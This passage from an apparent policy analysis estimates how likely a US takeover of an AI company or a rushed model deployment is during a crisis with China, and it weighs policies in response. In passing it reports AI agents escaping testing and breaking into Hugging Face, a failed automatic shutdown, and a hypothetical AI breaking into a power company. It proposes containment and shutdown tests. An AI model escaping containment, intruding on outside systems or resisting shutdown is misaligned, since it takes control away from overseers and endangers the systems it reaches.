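| US government has taken "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030 | March 2026 | Not given | 37% |
| The same event | June 2026 | Not given | 40% |
| Developer of the first AGI will "be part of a nationalized organization" | Late 2024 | 69 | 12% |
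| "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company before 2030 | Undated | 3 | 75% |
| US government will "functionally seize control of Anthropic" by the end of 2027 | Undated | 4 | 14% |

The last three rows are of little use here. The 12 per cent is from Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, which depends on who builds AGI first and does not mention a crisis. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) covers soft nationalization, but it had only three forecasters, too few for a meaningful consensus. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* comes closest to the definition of a takeover, because it includes the power to override the company's board on core decisions, but only four people had traded on it.

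Other questions are no help in estimating the chance of a seizure, however many people answer them, because they can resolve yes without one. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* would count a new government project that overtook the private companies, even though nobody would have seized anything. On a related Manifold question, traders put the chance at 31 per cent that, by mid-2030, the government will either nationalize OpenAI or use the Defense Production Act on it. A duty to report safety tests, like the one President Biden imposed in 2023, might count as using the Act.

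In the largest survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked what would follow if a leading laboratory were "nationalized or brought under direct state control", but not how likely that was. CFR received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, add that an outright US-China conflict would probably accelerate AI development and deployment. That is a reasonable expectation, but the survey questions covered the concentration of AI capabilities and the coherence of governance, not speed in a war.

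### Forecasts of war

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025. More than 40 per cent expected a world war within ten years, and 70 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. These figures are shares of respondents, not the probability of war. If every respondent had thought a world war 40 per cent likely, all of them could have answered "no", and the share expecting one would have been zero.

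In November 2025, 575 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15 per cent chance of war in MetaculusOutlooks and TomL's *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021). In casens' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), 886 forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance of an invasion by 2028. A linked forecast put the chance of a "full-scale blockade" of Taiwan before 2030 at 40 per cent, but from only 90 people. These figures suggest that forecasters expect most blockades to stop short of war with the United States.

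The wording of a question can also mislead forecasters about war. The median answer to Barnett's *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (2020) was July 2035 among 153 people, but Metaculus resolved the question with a date in April 2024, when the United States and China were not at war. A later version defined great powers by GDP, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and its 19 forecasters gave a median of April 2045.

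"Crisis" is even looser than "war". Experts surveyed by CFR gave a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026 at least an even chance, but they gave at least even odds to 28 of the 30 events on their list, which suggests that they readily gave high probabilities. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, expects Xi Jinping not to attack Taiwan in the coming years as long as it does not declare independence or cross Beijing's other red lines.

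### A worked example for 2027 to 2029

Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that the US government takes over an AI company between January 2027 and December 2029 because of a serious crisis with China. A crisis is serious here if officials in Washington expect to be fighting China within weeks. Limited wars do not count, since the United States fought Iran in 2026 without taking over an AI company.

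The war and blockade forecasts cover more than three years, so they need converting. If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over T years becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(3/T) over three years. The 15 per cent chance of war over about nine years becomes 5 per cent, and the 40 per cent chance of a blockade over about four years becomes 31 per cent. The war figure is a sensible low input because almost any war would begin with such a crisis, and the blockade figure is a sensible high input because some blockades might not cause one.

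The other inputs are judgements, and every number in the table is illustrative. Leaders might think frontier AI is decisive because they already use it for targeting and hacking, or they might care more about missiles and ships. A company might refuse to help, as Anthropic did, or lack the staff or computers to deliver. But its employees might also become more willing to help after an attack. If the company refused, officials could threaten it, buy from a rival or issue a narrower order before taking control.

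| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Low | Middle | High | Final result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crisis with China | 5% | 15% | 30% | 0.15% to 0.9% |
| Leaders think frontier AI decisive | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.23% to 0.68% |
| A company refuses or cannot deliver | 10% | 25% | 40% | 0.18% to 0.72% |
| The government takes over | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0.15% to 0.75% |
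| **All four multiplied** | **0.01%** | **0.45%** | **3.6%** | |

The chance of a crisis affects the estimate most, because its high value is six times its low value. Once a crisis has begun, that chance becomes 100 per cent and the middle estimate rises to 3 per cent, with a range of 0.2 to 12 per cent. The government's readiness to take over then affects the estimate most.

Even the high result is less than a tenth of Kalshi's 40 per cent. Traders may expect a takeover for reasons other than a war, such as an AI accident or a bankruptcy, or they may be counting weaker forms of control. But the result could also be too low, because every extra step reduces it and people often judge a late step without imagining that the earlier ones have happened. In the last row, a company is already withholding a model that the president believes the war may depend on. Someone who finds 30 per cent too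 low in that situation has reason to raise it.

The multiplication also leaves out other routes to a takeover. Officials might seize a cooperative company to protect its model from spies. If they did this in 5 per cent of the cases where leaders thought AI decisive and no company refused, the middle estimate would rise from 0.45 to about 0.68 per cent.

A rush requires fewer conditions than a takeover. Leaders only have to want a model before its testing can be finished. They don't have to believe AI will be decisive, and no company has to refuse their demands.

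| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Low | Middle | High | Final result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crisis with China | 5% | 15% | 30% | 2.1% to 12.6% |
| Officials want a model before testing is finished | 50% | 70% | 90% | 4.5% to 8.1% |
| Someone shortens, waives or skips the testing | 30% | 60% | 90% | 3.2% to 9.5% |
| **All three multiplied** | **0.75%** | **6.3%** | **24%** | |

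In the middle case, a rush is 14 times as likely as a takeover. The probability of a rush given a crisis is 42 per cent, with a range of 15 to 81 per cent. The decision about testing then matters most, and it depends heavily on whether anyone outside the chain of command can refuse. These figures mainly describe early military use of existing models. For a company that cuts its own tests during development under government pressure, 20 per cent would be a more cautious middle value for the last step, which gives 2.1 per cent overall. Neither figure includes rushes without a crisis, which commercial competition could cause at any time.

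Partial control needs a different method because it has already happened in peacetime. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models is the only known US order of its kind from 2023 to 2026. If the rate stays the same, one event in four years implies a 53 per cent chance of at least one more in the next three. Counting only 2025 and 2026 raises this to 78 per cent. A single event is weak evidence for any rate, but partial control is clearly much more likely than a takeover, and a crisis would probably make it even more likely.

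For China, the third step of the takeover calculation is hard to use, because a Chinese company would probably not refuse openly.

### Warning signs

The Cairo Review names four triggers for harder American measures. Each would leave signs that outsiders could look for:

- **A capability threshold.** A developer says that a model is too dangerous for general release because it can, for example, make biological engineering much easier or pursue long research projects alone. The sign is stronger if no rival can match the model within a few months, because officials then have no other supplier.
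- **Loss of visibility.** Officials learn of a major training run from the press, or a company stops giving them early access. Emergency reporting orders would suggest that they feel blind. Public information can also disappear: a Commerce Department page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined voluntary testing came down shortly after publication.
- **Military dependence.** Contracts start to demand guaranteed computing capacity or a right to override the company. Commanders tell Congress that they have no substitute for a particular model, or an exercise stops when the model goes offline.
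- **A geopolitical shock.** A Chinese model takes a clear lead across many benchmarks, or intelligence officials say that China's armed forces have put a frontier model into cyber or targeting systems. Discovery of a large foreign computing loophole would be a milder version.

A sign should raise the estimate more the likelier it is to appear before a takeover than otherwise. Suppose a crisis has begun, the chance of a takeover is 3 per cent, and commanders then report that they depend on one model. If such a report is three times as likely when a takeover is coming as when it is not, the odds rise from 3:97 to 9:97, and the probability to 8.5 per cent. Two signs with the same cause, such as a general's testimony and a news story about it, should count as one.

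Government preparations to run a company would be stronger evidence of a coming takeover than any of the four triggers. Such preparations include passing a law that authorises seizure, setting aside money for compensation, and appointing an official to manage the company's staff and computers. Compulsory security clearances for leading researchers would be an earlier sign, and forecasters on Metaculus gave a 36 per cent chance that they would be required before 2028. The clearest signs of a rush would be waivers reported to Congress, a safety report published only after a model is in use, and a shorter testing period for similar models.

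### Errors that distort the estimate

Counting threats as seizures would make takeovers look much more common than they are. Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but this did not give him control of the company. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. Threats can still give a government partial control, because a frightened company may change its behaviour. But a threat that works removes the need for a seizure, so frequent threats don't necessarily mean a takeover is near.

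An estimate also shouldn't rest on one administration's behavior. The United States elects a president in November 2028, so a new one will be in office for most of the last year of the worked example. The workshop participants named the 2028 and 2032 elections as sources of uncertainty. Even someone who expects the next president to handle AI companies as Trump has should also run the calculation for a president who dislikes public confrontation and for one who wants much stricter safety rules.

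Cases where alarm led officials to restrict AI are the easiest evidence to overlook. A list of rushed deployments would omit June 2026, when the government kept two models off the market because it feared what their users could do. A fair record would list every occasion when officials were alarmed about AI and note separately what happened to testing, public access and military use, because in a crisis with China the same officials might well block a model's public release and send it to the armed forces early.

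## Which policies would reduce the pressure to seize or rush

Governments can change several inputs in the worked example for 2027 to 2029 before any crisis begins. If rules agreed beforehand cut the chance that someone skips testing from 60 to 30 per cent, the estimated chance of a rush falls from 6.3 to 3.2 per cent. If contracts signed in peacetime cut the chance that a company refuses to supply a model from 25 to 10 per cent, the estimated chance of a takeover falls from 0.45 to 0.18 per cent. Rushes and takeovers need different policies because they have different causes.

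### Paying for safety before a crisis

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, shortening the delay from safety precautions has the same effect as lengthening the lead. Suppose again that full precautions delay a company by three months and that it leads its rival by one month. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent. If public money and better tools halved the delay, the risk would fall to 33 per cent without the rival's agreement.

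The money could pay for secure test environments, shared tools for monitoring agents, and evaluators with security clearances. The evaluators would take the longest to find, but the country would not need many. If five American developers each release four major models a year, and each model gets a 30-day review, fewer than two reviews are running on an average day. Companies tend to release models at the same time, so the government might want five teams, plus others for military uses.

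Even compulsory testing achieves little without enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a government centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if the centre misses its deadline. The requirement's effect therefore depends on the centre's capacity, and in a crisis the centre would probably have more models to test and fewer people free to test them.

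Evaluators also need independence. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Evaluators would find it harder to reject a model if that office wanted it quickly.

Public funding for testing has limits, because a company might use the weeks it saves to move faster. Cheaper testing also wouldn't protect a safeguard that blocks what the customer wants, such as a filter that stops a military unit from using a model's hacking skills.

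### The White House Accord and three bills

A common rule addresses a company's fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. The closest American equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

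- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

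These layers might have helped OpenAI in 2026. The first report of agents reaching the internet came in May, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A board committee that received the report could have asked then why testing was continuing.

However, each company sets its own minimum standards and apparently chooses its own evaluator. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that the companies face no stated penalties and do not seem to have to publish the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Some of the later deadlines are also not firm. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's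 model it does not slow the race.

The accord may prove most useful as a starting point for legislation. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Two weeks earlier, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had sent the Senate a letter that went further than the accord, calling for safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

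Members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
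| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, including for models used only inside the company |
| Limit on speed | None | None | The regulator could set one |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that could become a common rule on how fast companies advance AI. The regulator could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Hashim and colleagues think this would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Companies would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would make them pay for part of the risk they impose on others. The MONITOR Act would stop companies from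 releasing a model before it is approved, but they could still race to be first in line for approval.

A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If a regulator capped gains at half that rate, a company could gain 1.75 points a quarter. But Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for a single model was more than 3 points wide, so the regulator could not reliably tell from one quarter's results whether a company had broken the limit. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power used to train a model, is easier to check, although better training methods would still let companies improve their models within it.

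The proposals also have a timing problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and at the current rate the best score would rise by about 21 points in that time. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

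A weak law could be worse than none. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Even a strong law of this kind would do more to keep companies from rushing for commercial reasons than to keep a government from rushing in wartime. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model, but the secretary works for the president. A president who wanted a model before its tests were finished could tell the secretary not to block it.

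### Government access before release

Officials are more likely to take drastic action if a new model surprises them. The executive order of 2 June 2026 reduces that risk by inviting companies to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. According to Klare, the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the order a notable turn for an administration that had mostly left AI developers alone.

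The order rules out mandatory licensing and pre-clearance but still gives officials influence. Agencies that review a model also help choose which trusted partners get it before the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies already act as though they need permission, but without a published standard or a clear way to appeal. De Mooy (2026) criticises the framework's secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

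Giving the NSA the central role creates a conflict of interest. The agency knows a great deal about software flaws, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want a powerful hacking model for itself before testing is finished. The UK Atomic Energy Authority had a similar conflict at Windscale, where it judged the safety of its own reactors. A civilian evaluator could make the safety decision with advice from the NSA.

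Another part of the order tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, including for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This makes dangerous models less damaging once they are in use. With fewer unpatched systems, officials would have less reason to panic about the next model.

### Rules for emergencies

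American law has no takeover procedure written for AI companies. The surviving seizure power dates from 1916, and no court has decided whether it covers model weights. The emergency powers of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, are also unclear. Trump did not specify the force's powers when he announced it in October, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Stan reports that one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and whose office runs the board that can waive military tests. The same official could therefore press for a model, remove obstacles to using it and oversee the developer's safety promises.

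Congress could set limits that apply to any takeover, whichever law the president relies on. A takeover should require a written presidential order that identifies the company and explains what it refused to supply. In February 2026 contractors began reviewing their use of Claude because of an announcement that no statute authorised. A written order would at least give companies and judges a definite text to examine.

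An order to take over an AI company should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless Congress votes to extend it. Without a limit, government control can continue after the reason for it has ended, as Wilson's control of the railroads did. An AI company would be harder than a railroad to return in working order, because many of its researchers and customers might have left.

Judges should review the order within days and be able to see classified evidence. The United States already has a special court that considers secret surveillance applications. In wartime, judges tend to defer to the government, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Anthropic case. The law should therefore require the government to prove that it needs the model, that the company has refused a lawful request and that no other supplier can meet the need. Congress should also decide in advance how to calculate compensation.

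Emergency rules should also protect a few safety tests from any waiver. The list has to be short enough for commanders to accept:

- **Containment.** Testers try to make the model break out of the system where it will run.
- **Shutdown.** Operators switch the model off under realistic conditions. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September 2026.
- **Accuracy.** Users try the model on its intended task, with a maximum error rate set beforehand. Without a maximum, an army can measure a high error rate and accept it, as Israel reportedly did with Lavender.
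- **Bad data.** Testers include outdated and false records, as they could have done before the Minab strike, to see whether the software or its users notice.

Several teams could run these tests at the same time. An official with a fixed term and no responsibility for deployment should have the power to refuse a model that fails, as the FDA could refuse a Covid vaccine. Commanders could waive other tests in writing if they added a substitute precaution and an expiry date.

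Contracts signed in peacetime could prevent many of the disputes that might lead to a takeover. The Pentagon and several developers could agree on emergency prices, guaranteed computing capacity, forbidden uses and who would keep the models working. The military should also have at least two suppliers on its classified networks, so that it could replace one that refused. A second supplier would not solve the problem if its model was much weaker. A developer's staff might also refuse to honour a contract that their company had signed years earlier.

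### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have made some progress on AI since their presidents' May 2026 summit. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, but left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

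Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later but ended the summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, in statements reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

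A hotline between governments for reporting AI incidents could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, American officials might assume that China's armed forces were responsible unless the Chinese government quickly explained what had happened. It could do that only if the company had noticed the break-in, so better monitoring inside companies would make a hotline more useful. In July 2026, OpenAI took at least six days to detect its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

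The channel could fail for political reasons. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. The first AI dialogue was part of trade talks, so a new tariff dispute could interrupt the next one. At the September summit, the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months. A government could also falsely describe a deliberate cyberattack as an AI accident.

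On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, the threshold for sending an alert was still unclear, and neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

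### Checking a limit on computing power

A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but it does not slow either country down. The two governments would need a limit that each could check. Computing power is the most promising thing to limit because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could compare a country's declared chips with sales records, visit data centres and measure their power use.

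Large training runs are easier for inspectors to find than small ones because they use more power. An Nvidia H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes. The 2,048 similar chips that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model need only about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could hide. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on the largest training runs much more easily than a complete ban.

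Sales records are also unreliable. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. The United States would have to improve its own records before it could check China's declarations. It has also made an agreement on chips politically harder by tightening its controls on remote computing just as the November talks were due.

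The usual objection is that a state at war will not let its enemy inspect its data centres, and this is almost certainly correct. The computers inside might also be guiding weapons, and an inspector could help the enemy choose targets. Satellites would still show a data centre's size and cooling equipment, but not whether its computers were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

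Inspections would still be useful before a war. If training a new model takes three months, a government that expels inspectors and immediately breaks the limit gives its rival about three months' warning. If inspections showed that neither side was close to a decisive advantage, leaders would have less reason to attack out of fear. The agreement would probably collapse once fighting started, so neither country should rely on it as its only protection.

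### The case against slowing down and planning ahead

Slowing down could put a less careful state in the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, that a unilateral ban on developing superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited a superintelligence plan from Alibaba's chief executive, with more than $53 billion of investment, as evidence of Chinese ambition. Roussel and colleagues' model gives the warning some support, since in some cases the leading state pauses while its rival keeps racing.

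China might well be less careful if it took the lead in AI. Its binding rules mostly cover the content that AI shows the public, and its guidance on loss of control is voluntary. Rendall and colleagues think the United States should improve safety both alone and with China, partly to avoid provoking a race that China has not yet joined. But if they are wrong about China's intentions, a long American pause could be a serious mistake.

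The objection is right about a long pause by one country, but much less persuasive against a short delay. Chinese models have trailed American ones by at least four months since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure. A domestic rule that delayed American companies by three months in total would have left them ahead throughout that period, though only barely when the gap was smallest. A one-year delay would need China to accept a similar limit. Testing staff, hotlines and limits on emergency powers hardly slow development, so the objection barely applies to them.

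Congress could try to protect the US lead by suspending a speed limit on AI development when China gets too close. The law would have to specify in advance how to measure the gap and let an independent body do the measuring. Otherwise, officials who disliked the limit could choose a benchmark that justified suspending it.

A separate objection is that planning for a takeover makes one more likely. In 1952, a cumbersome requisition procedure was one of the obstacles Truman faced. If Congress created a convenient procedure, a compensation fund and an office ready to run an AI company, the next president would face fewer. China might also see these steps as preparation for war.

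The worked example shows how planning could raise or lower the risk of a takeover. Suppose that, once a company has refused, preparation raises the chance of a takeover from 30 to 50 per cent. The overall estimate rises from 0.45 to 0.75 per cent. If the same preparation includes supply contracts that cut the chance of a refusal from 25 to 10 per cent, the estimate falls to 0.3 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a government should negotiate contracts before it builds an office to run companies.

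Congress can also limit takeovers without making them easier, by adding an expiry date, court review and compulsory tests to existing powers. Someone who wants a single state project because it would have no domestic rival would probably find these limits too restrictive. Congress might repeal them within days in a very large war, but they would offer more protection in limited wars and undeclared crises, when Congress has less reason to hurry.

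The table shows when each policy would be most useful and what governments would need to prepare.

| Policy | Peace | Rising tension | Open war | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing capacity | Best time to build it | Useful | Useful if the evaluators can refuse a model | Cleared staff and secure computers |
| Voluntary audits under the accord | Useful for finding faults | Weak | Very weak | Published standards and independent auditors |
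| Common rule on speed | Best time to start | Possible if the delay is short or China matches it | Unlikely to last | A law and a way to measure compliance |
| Government access before release | Useful | Useful for avoiding surprises | Risky if the reviewer also wants the model | A civilian evaluator and clear standards |
| Emergency supply contracts | Best time to negotiate | Time to rehearse | Useful | At least two capable suppliers |
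| Limits on takeovers | Best time to pass them | Harder to pass | Useful unless Congress repeals them | A law and judges with access to secret evidence |
| Tests that nobody can waive | Time to practise | Useful | Most useful | A law and an official who can refuse |
| US-China incident channel | Time to test it | Most useful | Useful if both sides answer | Named staff and agreed thresholds |
| Limits on computing power with inspections | Best time to start | Useful as an early warning | Likely to collapse | Reliable chip records and agreed inspections |
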